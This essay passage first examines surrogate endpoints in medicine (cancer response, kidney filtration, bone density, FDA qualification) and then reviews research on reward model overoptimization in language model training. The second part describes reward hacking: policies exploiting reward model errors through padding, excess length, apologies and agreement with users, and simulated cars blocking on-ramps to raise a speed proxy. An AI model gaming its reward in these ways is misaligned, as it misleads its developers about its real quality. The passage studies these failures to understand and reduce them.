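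The anti-EGFR figure is much less certain. Most of the predicted benefit comes from the intercept, and a drug in this class that did not change the response rate would still have a predicted hazard ratio of 0.82. However, the intercept's interval includes zero, and eight trials are too few to show whether these drugs delay progression in a way that tumour response does not capture.

The results for the next step, from progression-free survival to overall survival, vary less than the slopes suggest.

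| Class | Trials | Intercept | Slope | Predicted hazard ratio for death if the hazard ratio for progression is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 15 | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.05) | 0.32 (0.09 to 0.55) | 0.89 |
| Anti-EGFR | 9 | −0.05 (−0.29 to 0.30) | 0.13 (−0.54 to 1.03) | 0.91 |
| Anti-angiogenic | 11 | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) | 0.48 (0.17 to 0.80) | 0.89 |

The three classes give almost the same prediction here. By the usual criteria, progression-free survival qualifies as a surrogate for chemotherapy and anti-angiogenic drugs but not for anti-EGFR drugs, because the interval for the anti-EGFR slope includes zero. However, that interval also includes the slopes of both other classes. The nine anti-EGFR trials are compatible with a surrogate that works as well as it does for chemotherapy, twice as well, or not at all, so they leave its value for this class very uncertain and do not show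 that the class differs from the others.

The criteria are also weak when data are scarce. A class passes the intercept test if the interval for the intercept includes zero, and a wider interval is more likely to include it. The anti-EGFR drugs pass, although their interval would allow a drug with no effect on progression to cut deaths by a quarter or raise them by a third. The test is meant to detect off-target effects, but it is least likely to do so in classes with few trials. Papanikos and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may do better to drop fixed criteria and look at the width of the prediction interval for the new drug.

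### Letting classes share information

Eight or nine trials are too few to fit a line with any precision, so Papanikos and colleagues used data from all the classes to help estimate the line for each one. In their full-sharing model, the slopes of all the classes come from one bell curve, whose centre and spread the model estimates from the data, and the intercepts come from another. The model pulls each class's estimate towards the centre, most strongly for classes with few trials.

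The partial-sharing model makes a more cautious assumption. Each class's slope may either come from the same distribution as the other classes' slopes or be unrelated to them. Both possibilities start with a probability of 50 percent, which is then updated using the data.

Sharing information across drug classes changed the conclusion about tumour response as a marker for anti-EGFR drugs. Under full sharing, the slope moved from −0.14 to −0.19, its interval no longer included zero, and the marker passed all the criteria. No anti-EGFR trials had been added, so the extra certainty came from chemotherapy and anti-angiogenic trials, on the assumption that the classes resemble one another. That assumption is what is in dispute when a marker is applied to a different mechanism.

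Papanikos and colleagues also tested the models by leaving out each trial's result in turn and predicting it from the rest. Full sharing reduced the typical error for anti-EGFR drugs from 0.13 to 0.11 on the logarithmic scale, but raised it for anti-angiogenic drugs from 0.15 to 0.21 because it pulled their unusual slope towards those of the other classes.

In one simulation with known true slopes, three of five drug classes had a good surrogate, but one of those three had only four trials. When each class was analyzed separately, the surrogate in that small class was identified as good 6 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent under full sharing. The two classes with a poor surrogate rarely passed under any method. Full sharing therefore helped the class with few trials, but the classes with a poor surrogate had eight and ten trials, so the simulation did not test a poor surrogate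 in a class with almost no data.

In another set-up, closer to the case of a new mechanism, four classes had slopes between 1.55 and 1.70 and the fifth had a slope of 0.60. When the fifth class had eight trials, the partial-sharing model gave a weight of 0.31 to its belonging with the others. When it had four trials, the weight was higher, at 0.80, even though there was less evidence about the class.

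Even the partial version can give a new class its own slope but shares the intercepts fully, so it still assumes that drugs in different classes have similar effects that don't act through the marker. A new mechanism is especially likely to break that assumption.

### Lung and liver cancer

Elsewhere in oncology, the strongest evidence for progression-free survival also comes from older treatments. Mauguen, Pignon and colleagues (2013), in *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, analysed the records of 15,071 patients with lung cancer in 60 trials. The surrogate was the time to relapse or death for patients who had surgery, and progression-free survival for those with locally advanced disease. The trial-level R² ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across six treatment comparisons. When they predicted each trial's effect on survival from the other trials, the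 observed effect fell within the 95 percent prediction interval in 62 of 65 cases.

Part of this agreement is built in, because a death counts as an event in both the surrogate and the outcome. In the trials that compared chemotherapy after surgery with no chemotherapy, patients had 2,525 relapses or deaths, and 2,163 patients died. Still, the relationship was very consistent for these treatments. Mauguen and colleagues cautioned that it does not automatically extend to targeted drugs. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had already used progression-free survival to approve two targeted drugs for lung cancers with a mutation in EGFR. It approved gefitinib in 2009 and a wider use of erlotinib in 2011.

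There are good reasons to expect surrogate markers validated for other cancer drugs to be less reliable for immunotherapy. Checkpoint inhibitors, the main kind of immunotherapy, block signals that restrain the immune system. Immune cells that then move into a tumour can make it look larger on a scan, so doctors may record progression in a patient whom the drug is helping. Some patients also benefit late.

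Yet in liver cancer, progression-free survival tracked overall survival more closely under immunotherapy than under kinase inhibitors, an older class of drugs that block growth signals inside cells. Giuffrida, Celsa and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Scenario in the Assessment of Radiological Response for Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, report an R² of 0.89 in 11 studies of checkpoint inhibitors and 0.50 in 38 studies of kinase inhibitors. These figures are not comparable with the ones for lung cancer, because the analysts used survival times instead of hazard ratios, which changed during follow-up in two-thirds of the kinase-inhibitor trials. Eleven studies is also a small sample, and Giuffrida and colleagues caution that progression-free survival may miss part of immunotherapy's benefit.

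The same review describes a rule that also held for the new drug class, at least for a time. Llovet and colleagues had examined 21 earlier studies of drugs for advanced liver cancer, none of them immunotherapies, and proposed that a drug is likely to prolong life only if its hazard ratio for progression or death is below 0.6. In six later trials that included checkpoint inhibitors, survival improved only in the two with a ratio below 0.6.

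The rule then failed in the HIMALAYA trial, which Abou-Alfa and colleagues reported in 2022. A combination of two checkpoint inhibitors reduced deaths (hazard ratio 0.78) but barely affected progression (0.90). Anyone who relied on the rule would have rejected a treatment that helped patients live longer. When a drug works by a new mechanism, a surrogate can understate its benefit as well as overstate it.

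### Kidney disease

A surrogate that works across treatments is more likely in kidney disease. The kidneys filter blood at a rate that falls as chronic kidney disease advances. Kidney failure can take decades to develop, so trials often measure how fast the filtration rate declines instead.

In 2023, Inker and colleagues pooled 66 studies of many kinds of treatment, with 186,312 participants. A treatment's effect on the average decline in kidney filtration over three years predicted its effect on kidney outcomes with an R² of 0.97 (0.82 to 1.00), and they found no evidence that this relationship differed between types of kidney disease. As with progression-free survival, the marker and the outcome overlap, because the outcome included very low filtration and a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to estimate filtration, as well as dialysis and transplants.

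How filtration is measured matters because drugs affect it differently. Some of the most useful drugs lower the pressure inside the kidney's filters, so filtration drops within weeks and then declines more slowly than it would have without the drug. Inker and colleagues also tried a measure that starts three months into treatment, which leaves out the early drop. Its R² was only 0.55 (0.25 to 0.77).

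The later measure leaves out any early drop in filtration. In an invented example, untreated patients lose 4 units of filtration a year. Patients on drug A lose 2 units at the start and then 3 a year. Patients on drug B also lose 3 a year, but without the early drop.

| | Loss after 1 year | Loss after 3 years | Yearly loss after the early period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Drug A | 5 | 11 | 3 |
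| Drug B | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The two drugs score the same in the last column, although patients on drug B keep more of their kidney function. A trial that stopped after a year would make drug A look harmful. The three-year measure ranks them correctly, so a surrogate may work across mechanisms only when it is measured over a particular period.

Albuminuria, the leakage of protein into the urine, has weaker support. In 2019, Heerspink and colleagues pooled 41 treatment comparisons with 29,979 participants. They found an R² of 0.47, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.96, which ranges from almost no predictive value to almost perfect prediction.

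### A class with no trials

Pooling helps most with a class that already has several outcome trials, and least with the first drug in a new class. The colorectal results suggest how little it helps with a new class. The three slopes from tumour response to progression have a mean of −0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.34. If they are a random sample of the slopes that drug classes might have, a sample of only three gives a 95 percent prediction interval for a fourth class's slope of about −2.1 to 1.3.

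For a drug that doubles the odds of a response, with the intercept set to zero, that means a hazard ratio anywhere between 0.23 and 2.5. The calculation is crude because it treats the three slopes as exact, but a more careful one would still be limited by the small number of classes. A hundred more chemotherapy trials would give a precise estimate of one of the three slopes but almost no information about how much slopes vary from class to class.

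Random sampling is a generous assumption, because a drug that works in an entirely new way is not a random draw from earlier classes. To argue that it will behave like them, researchers need biological evidence, such as the shared last step in how the successful LDL drugs work.

The lines can also shift for reasons unrelated to mechanism. In many cancer trials, patients in the control group switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses. This doesn't change the difference in progression but shrinks the difference in survival, so the slope falls. If switching is more common in trials of newer drugs, the newer class will appear to have a worse surrogate. A drug's line may also depend on the control treatment, which varied between trials because Papanikos and colleagues grouped them by the experimental drug alone.

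### What the rules say about mechanism

Regulators have recognized the problem in writing since at least 1998. That year the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together the regulators of the European Union, Japan and the United States, completed its E9 guideline, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*. The guideline warns that a link between surrogate and outcome found with one drug may not hold for another with "a different mode of action".

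The guideline lists three kinds of evidence for a surrogate: biological plausibility, studies showing that it predicts patients' outcomes, and trials showing that effects on the surrogate correspond to effects on the outcome. It does not specify how much more of each a new mechanism requires. ICH also warns that a surrogate may not measure the benefit in a form that regulators can weigh against side effects, and statistical validation does not remove this problem. For example, it is hard to weigh a 5 percent rise in bone density against a stroke.

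According to the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, the agency decides case by case whether to accept a surrogate, based partly on the drug's mechanism, the disease, the patients and the other treatments available. The table has a column for mechanism. If a drug receives accelerated approval based on a surrogate and later trials fail to show the expected benefit, the agency stops accepting the surrogate for that use.

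The column restricts less than it seems to. For LDL cholesterol, the mechanism is listed as "lipid-lowering", which describes what a drug does to the marker but not how, so evacetrapib would have qualified. The entry for haemoglobin A1c in diabetes, "glucose-lowering", is just as broad. For amyloid plaques in Alzheimer's disease, the entry is "monoclonal antibody", which is a type of molecule rather than a mechanism. Other entries are narrower, such as those for adults with HIV, which specify antiviral drugs and use the virus in the blood or antibodies to it as the marker. Interleukin-2 therefore could not have qualified by raising CD4 counts.

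The FDA labels many entries "mechanism agnostic", which means that drugs with many mechanisms are associated with the surrogate. Blood pressure, kidney filtration and protein in the urine in certain kidney diseases all have this label, as do 15 of the 21 entries for adult cancers. For blood pressure, many trials of different drug classes support the label. For some of the cancer markers, the label reflects how widely companies have used the marker more than evidence that it works for every mechanism. Complete response in breast cancer has the label despite a trial-level R² of 0.03, but the FDA accepts it only for accelerated approval.

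For myeloma, the table lists progression-free survival for traditional approval and lasting response for accelerated or traditional approval, and it labels both mechanism agnostic. In the BELLINI trial, venetoclax doubled progression-free survival without a clear gain in overall survival, so the label is hard to defend as a claim about biology. It makes more sense as a starting point for discussion, since the FDA still reviews each drug separately and can ask for survival data.

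Regulators can approve a drug if it clearly helps, but health technology assessment bodies, which advise health services on whether to pay for it, also need to estimate from the surrogate how much it helps. Guidance from only five of 17 such bodies addresses whether a surrogate relationship transfers to a new setting.

### Bone density becomes a qualified surrogate

In December 2025 the FDA formally qualified bone density as a surrogate for a defined use, so any company can now rely on it for that use without negotiating again. It is the first surrogate to pass the agency's qualification programme, according to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), which made the request.

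Before this, the FDA mostly used bone density to extend a drug's approval from one group of patients to another. A company first had to show that its drug prevented spinal fractures in women after menopause. It could then use density to win approval for the same drug in men, or in patients whose osteoporosis came from steroid treatment. Because the drug had already been shown to prevent fractures, the FDA never had to rely on density as evidence that an untested mechanism worked.

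The FDA (2025) now lets companies use bone density in place of fractures in large late-stage trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The qualified measure is the percentage change in density at the hip after 24 months, measured by an X-ray scan. The agency's announcement specifies the patients, body part, scan and timing, but places no limit on the drug's mechanism. The applicants had asked for a similarly broad use, for "investigational anti-osteoporosis drug treatments", according to the FDA's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update* (2016).

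The evidence came from SABRE, a project that gathered data on 160,000 patients in 52 randomized trials, according to the University of California, San Francisco, where its co-leader Dennis Black works. In *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) used 22 of the project's placebo-controlled trials, with 122,235 participants, to test whether the drug's mechanism matters. Seventeen trials tested antiresorptive drugs, which slow the breakdown of old bone. The other five tested three drugs that stimulate new bone by imitating parathyroid hormone; romosozumab, which both stimulates new bone and slows breakdown; and odanacatib, which slows breakdown while largely sparing the formation of new bone.

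Vilaca and colleagues had too few trials of non-antiresorptive drugs to fit a separate line for them, so they compared the R² for all drugs with the R² for antiresorptives alone.

| Fractures | Density measured at | R², all drugs | R², antiresorptives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal, seen on X-ray | 24 months | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| All that caused symptoms | 24 months | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Spinal, seen on X-ray | 12 months | 0.59 | 0.70 |
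| All that caused symptoms | 12 months | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Vilaca and colleagues conclude that bone density predicts protection against fractures whatever the drug's mechanism. Their comparison at 24 months, the time point that the FDA qualified, can hardly support so broad a conclusion. Only two of its roughly 15 trials, of teriparatide and odanacatib, tested anything other than an antiresorptive, too few to change the R² much. Both fell on the regression line, which is more informative. Trials in which patients took a bone-building drug followed by an antiresorptive also fitted the pattern. At 12 months, where all five trials of other treatments could contribute, the fit was slightly looser when they were included.

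The analysis also gives a threshold for predicting, with 95 percent confidence, that a drug will reduce fractures that cause symptoms. The drug must raise hip density by about 2 percent more than placebo over 24 months. This threshold hardly changes if the antiresorptives are analysed alone (2.04 against 2.07 percent).

There is a biological reason to expect bone density to work as a surrogate across drug classes. In Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021), Black said that all these drugs work mainly by strengthening bone, which density reflects. That is true of the drugs in the pooled trials. But none of the 22 trials tested sodium fluoride, which made bone denser but more brittle, and a similar drug would still fit the wording of the FDA's announcement.

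The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that fluoride was an exception because it changed the chemistry of bone mineral directly, while nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that remove or build bone. It adds that companies must now show in animals that density and bone strength rise together before they test a drug in people, and that fluoride would fail this test. If so, the animal test screens out drugs whose mechanism raises density without strengthening bone. The R² from the pooled trials cannot do this by itself, so those trials are useful only for drugs that have passed the animal test.

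### The price of waiting

Strict rules also harm patients by delaying drugs that work. Trials that count fractures typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants and three to five years, and cost more than $500 million, according to IFP. Black estimated that a trial measuring bone density could be done with 2,000 people over two to three years. Few companies have been developing osteoporosis drugs, and some that might cannot afford a fracture trial. About a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. Many of them are already frail and would have died anyway, but the fracture does cause some of the deaths.

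Validation can be slow. SABRE took 12 years, even though every trial it needed had already measured bone density. Its organizers spent much of that time finding data and negotiating with the companies that held them. The total budget was about two million dollars. If regulators required this much work for each marker and each new mechanism, most markers would never qualify.

Part of the case for strictness is that large trials can detect harms as well as fractures. Odanacatib raised bone density and prevented fractures, as the line predicted, but Merck abandoned it because a trial programme of more than 16,000 women revealed an increased risk of stroke. Suppose a drug raises the risk of stroke during a trial from 10 to 14 in 1,000. With 16,000 women split evenly, investigators would expect 80 strokes in one group and 112 in the other, which is enough to cause concern. With 2,000 women, they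 would expect 10 and 14, a difference they couldn't distinguish from chance. Measuring density instead of fractures removes the need for a large trial, and therefore the best opportunity to detect such a harm.

Which policy prevents more harm depends on how often the marker is wrong and how soon anyone finds out. For example, ten drugs with new mechanisms might all improve an accepted marker, while eight of them each prevent 1,000 fractures a year and two each cause 1,000. If regulators approve all ten on the marker, three years before outcome trials would have finished, the eight good drugs prevent 24,000 fractures in those three years. If outcome trials continue after approval and expose the two bad drugs on schedule, those drugs cause 6,000 fractures, so approving early prevents 18,000 on balance. But if nobody runs the trials, the bad drugs go on causing 2,000 fractures a year, and 12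 years after approval they have cancelled the 24,000 prevented by approving early.

The figures of eight and two are invented, and no one has good ones to replace them. The follow-up trial is the part that regulators control, but it is also the hardest part to secure once a drug is on sale, because patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo and the company has less to gain from the result.

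## Proofs and controlled experiments on reward models under optimization

Medical researchers have to wait years for an outcome trial to show whether a marker was misleading. Reward model researchers can find out much sooner whether a reward model is misleading, because they can construct the true reward themselves. They train a policy on an imperfect reward model, measure the true reward during training, and then repeat the experiment with one thing changed.

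### A large model in place of the human

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing human judges with a large "gold" reward model, because human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed. The gold model had six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and its score was the true reward by definition. It chose the better answer in each pair, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and tracked both that model's score and the gold model's.

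At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the small model's score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true reward over the starting policy. The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gain shrinks as the policy moves away from where it started.

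The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The table uses sample values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 |

A developer would have to pick the best of about 1,400 outputs to reach the peak. Halving β would double the gain at the peak to 2.5 and move the peak to 25 nats.

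Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the first using values of *n* up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The second fails very close to the starting policy, where its upward slope becomes infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, which training four times on the same comparisons did not. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

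The experiment leaves out errors by human raters, who, as Gao and colleagues note, sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. The gold model's scores are correct by definition, so the curves measure only how badly a reward model copies the gold model. A real system is also affected by the raters' errors.

### How far more data goes

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. They first proved a ceiling on the gain in true reward:

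gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread of true rewards among outputs, and p is the chance that a given output is a possible answer to a given request. The proof assumes true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution and that researchers choose the pairs to compare without knowing the rewards.

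The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. If K is already larger than the data term, moving the policy further cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimization. More data raises it, but slowly. When p is 1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37 percent.

Aouad and colleagues then tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, the best true reward closely followed the square root of log M (R² of 0.992). Plain log M fitted nearly as well (0.990), so the exact formula remains uncertain, but both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong. The team selected among outputs of a fixed policy instead of training a new one, and no humans took part.

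### High accuracy on the old outputs

Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts unseen comparisons from the same source as its training data. A reward model can do well on this test and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose it correctly scores 999 of every 1,000 outputs from the initial policy but gives its highest score to the remaining one, which is worthless. Its average error is tiny, yet a policy that produces only that kind of worthless output has a KL divergence from the initial policy of just ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. That is less than the 10 nats that reinforcement learning covered in OpenAI's summarization work before the true reward fell. If the reward model misjudged only one output in a million, the divergence would still be only 13.8 nats.

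*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise shows, in general terms, that errors on high-scoring outputs matter most. Under a KL penalty of strength λ, the optimal policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/λ) and then rescales. With λ equal to 1, if one output scores 5 points more than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 148. For this reason, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) judges a reward model by the true reward of the policy it leads to, rather than by its average prediction error.

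A policy can exploit a reward model's error on a rare output only if it produces that output. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified policy that if the reward model is wrong only about outputs the starting policy almost never produces, training on its scores gives nearly the same result as training on the true reward. But the required rarity grows exponentially with the length of training, so this protection lasts only for short training.

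Shang and colleagues also showed that some reward errors help training. In one simulation, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the others had −1. When the policy started out much more likely to produce the mediocre output, training on the true reward stalled at that output for a long time. Training on a false reward that gave the mediocre output −1 reached the best output sooner. So a reward model's average error can understate or overstate the damage it will do.

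### Rare but enormous errors

Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are heavy-tailed in this sense, unlike a bell curve.

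For example, suppose the chance that an error exceeds *t* points is 1/*t*³. A new policy copies the starting policy, except that it raises the chance of producing an output with an error above *t* to 10/*t*.

| t | Share of outputs with errors above t | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

The average score rises by 15 points, but the true reward barely changes because nearly all the outputs are the same as before. Such a policy incurs almost no KL penalty.

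If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, Kwa and colleagues proved that the true reward rises without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided it has no upper limit of its own. Light tails and independence both matter. In one of their counterexamples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but they occur only among outputs of middling quality. The highest scores go to middling outputs with large positive errors, so choosing by score eventually yields no gain in true reward.

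To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models. The scores looked light-tailed on text that a language model had written. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but found none that would let a policy raise its average score much while staying close to the original model. A policy that used the best string 1 percent of the time would diverge from that model by more than 13 nats and raise its average score by only 0.026.

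Light tails make Gao and colleagues' results harder to explain, because light-tailed errors that are independent of an output's true quality should not make that quality peak and then fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent, and that the features that earn an output an undeserved score also tend to make it worse. They also could not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

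### A correlation under one policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the traffic around them. The goal is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy reward is average speed. Among human drivers, higher average speed is correlated with shorter journeys. But the cars trained on this reward blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move faster while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

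Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy by its correlation, *r*, with the true reward under a particular reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. They say reward hacking has occurred if a policy optimized for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the reference policy. They then prove a lower bound:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in units of its standard deviation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures how far the new policy has moved, but it grows much faster than KL divergence when the policy does things that were previously rare. The bound does not apply if the new policy does anything the reference policy never does.

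Suppose *r* is 0.8. If the proxy rises by 1.5 and χ² is 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. If further training raises the proxy by 2.5 in total but χ² reaches 25, the lower bound is −0.625, so the theorem no longer rules out a fall in the true reward. A stronger correlation lets the policy move further before this guarantee is lost, but any imperfect correlation leaves a distance beyond which there is no guarantee.

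### When quality and padding compete

In the traffic example, the proxy becomes a worse guide as behaviour changes. Overoptimization can also occur when the reward model makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose an answer contains *x* units of useful content and *y* units of padding, and limited space means that 2x + y cannot exceed 3. The true reward is *x*, but the reward model scores the answer as x + y.

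| Stage of training | Content | Padding | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space is full | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| End | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

At first there is room for both content and padding, so training adds both and the true reward rises. Once the space is full, replacing one unit of content with the two units of padding that fit in its place raises the score by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1.

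Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the same geometry applies to any task with a finite number of situations and actions. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When optimization reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along that face, and moving in the new direction may lower the true reward.

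"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" reports 30,400 simulations on small artificial tasks. In 19.3 percent of them, the true reward rose and then fell as the proxy reward was optimized. That figure depends on how the tasks and rewards were generated, so it does not predict how often language models will be overoptimized. The paper also gives a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the task, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the assumed angle could start to fall.

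### Features that merely accompany quality

The proofs do not explain where a reward model's errors come from. The cause most similar to that of surrogate marker failure in medicine is causal confusion, in which a model learns to rely on a feature that correlates with quality but does not contribute to it.

Suppose raters care only about how many facts an answer contains, and every answer in the comparisons has one fact per 100 words. A reward model that counts facts and one that counts words predict the raters' choices equally well, and so does any mixture of the two. Suppose training happens to produce an even mixture:

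score = 0.5 × facts + 0.5 × (words/100)

| Answer | Facts | Words | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| Better | 5 | 500 | 5 | 5 |
| Padded | 3 | 900 | 6 | 3 |

The score is correct for the first two answers and for every answer in the training data. But the reward model predicts that 73 percent of raters would choose the padded answer over the better one, when none would. Facts correspond to D in the D-M-Y model, and words to M. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the number of facts and the number of words would still increase together.

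Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* and found that irrelevant features, noisy preferences and incomplete information about the situation can all make it worse. Optimizing the resulting rewards pushed policies outside the training distribution, where predicted rewards were high but true rewards were low. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a related failure in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so a system could learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

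Length is the best-known feature of this kind in language models. Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. A more recent experiment, *Better Call Reward* (2026), trained a model on legal reasoning with a proxy reward and logged the true reward alongside it. The proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers, while the true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew by an average of 87 words, and many ran into the length limit. The true reward never rose, so this was not overoptimization in the strict sense, in which the true reward rises and then falls.

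Tone can have a similar effect. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Reward models can also favor agreement with the user, which was one reason OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025. Raters may have good reasons to like an apology or agreement in many answers, so these features are harder to dismiss as noise than a random quirk of the data.

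### The same reward model with a new policy

Many experiments train one policy and one reward model together, so they do not show whether the reward model would work for a different policy. McKinney, Duan and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by reusing learned rewards to train new policies from random starting points, and found that this could fail. A learned reward can therefore appear to work because of the particular policy that trained alongside it.

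Larger tests on language models also find that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four in most categories. They then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers written by the language model Tulu 3. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose.

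The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with 17 different reward models. When the reward model and the policy came from the same lineage and used similar training requests, Tulu's average on nine tasks rose from 54 to around 60, with similar results for reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark. When the reward model came from a different lineage, performance dropped significantly, and some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy. Even a small difference in lineage could lead to this drop, since one of the mismatched families was built on the same Llama base model as Tulu.

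In both tests, the outputs initially came from the same Tulu model, so unfamiliarity with Tulu's writing does not fully explain the failures. A mismatched reward model could pick out Tulu's better answers but could not guide its training. One plausible reason is that choosing the best of 16 moves a policy only 1.8 nats from its starting point, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new kinds of output. But Malik and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and the mismatch may also affect training in other ways.

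Shang and colleagues found an even weaker link between accuracy and usefulness. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. They devised accuracy measures that ignore errors unlikely to affect training. These usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

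One reason to distrust such benchmarks, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that they often use outputs from other models, whereas training uses outputs from the current policy. Even perfect accuracy on the current policy's outputs may not be enough. Malik and colleagues cite evidence that a policy learns little from a reward model that ranks its outputs correctly but scores them almost equally.

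### Penalties and ensembles

The KL penalty is the standard remedy, and experiments show that it works mainly by stopping the policy early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the reward model's score when the policy had moved a given distance from its starting point, but it did not measurably improve the true reward at that distance. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

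Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments, including a language model and a simulated insulin pump. The pump's true reward was the patient's health, but the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. The table shows the median true reward from five runs of each method.

| Training | Language model | Insulin pump (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
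| Proxy without a penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on situations and actions | 16.94 | −47.6 |

For the language model, both penalties prevented a large loss but improved little on the reference policy, and the difference between them was smaller than the spread between runs of the KL version. For the insulin pump, the KL penalty prevented disaster but didn't improve on the reference policy. A slightly lower dose each time keeps the pump's actions close to the original ones, but over many doses it can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty did better because it also took into account the situations the policy reached. This could matter for AI agents that take many steps, but it makes no difference when a language model gives a single answer.

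These are also the best results from a range of penalty strengths. A developer without access to the true reward would have to guess which one to use, though the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

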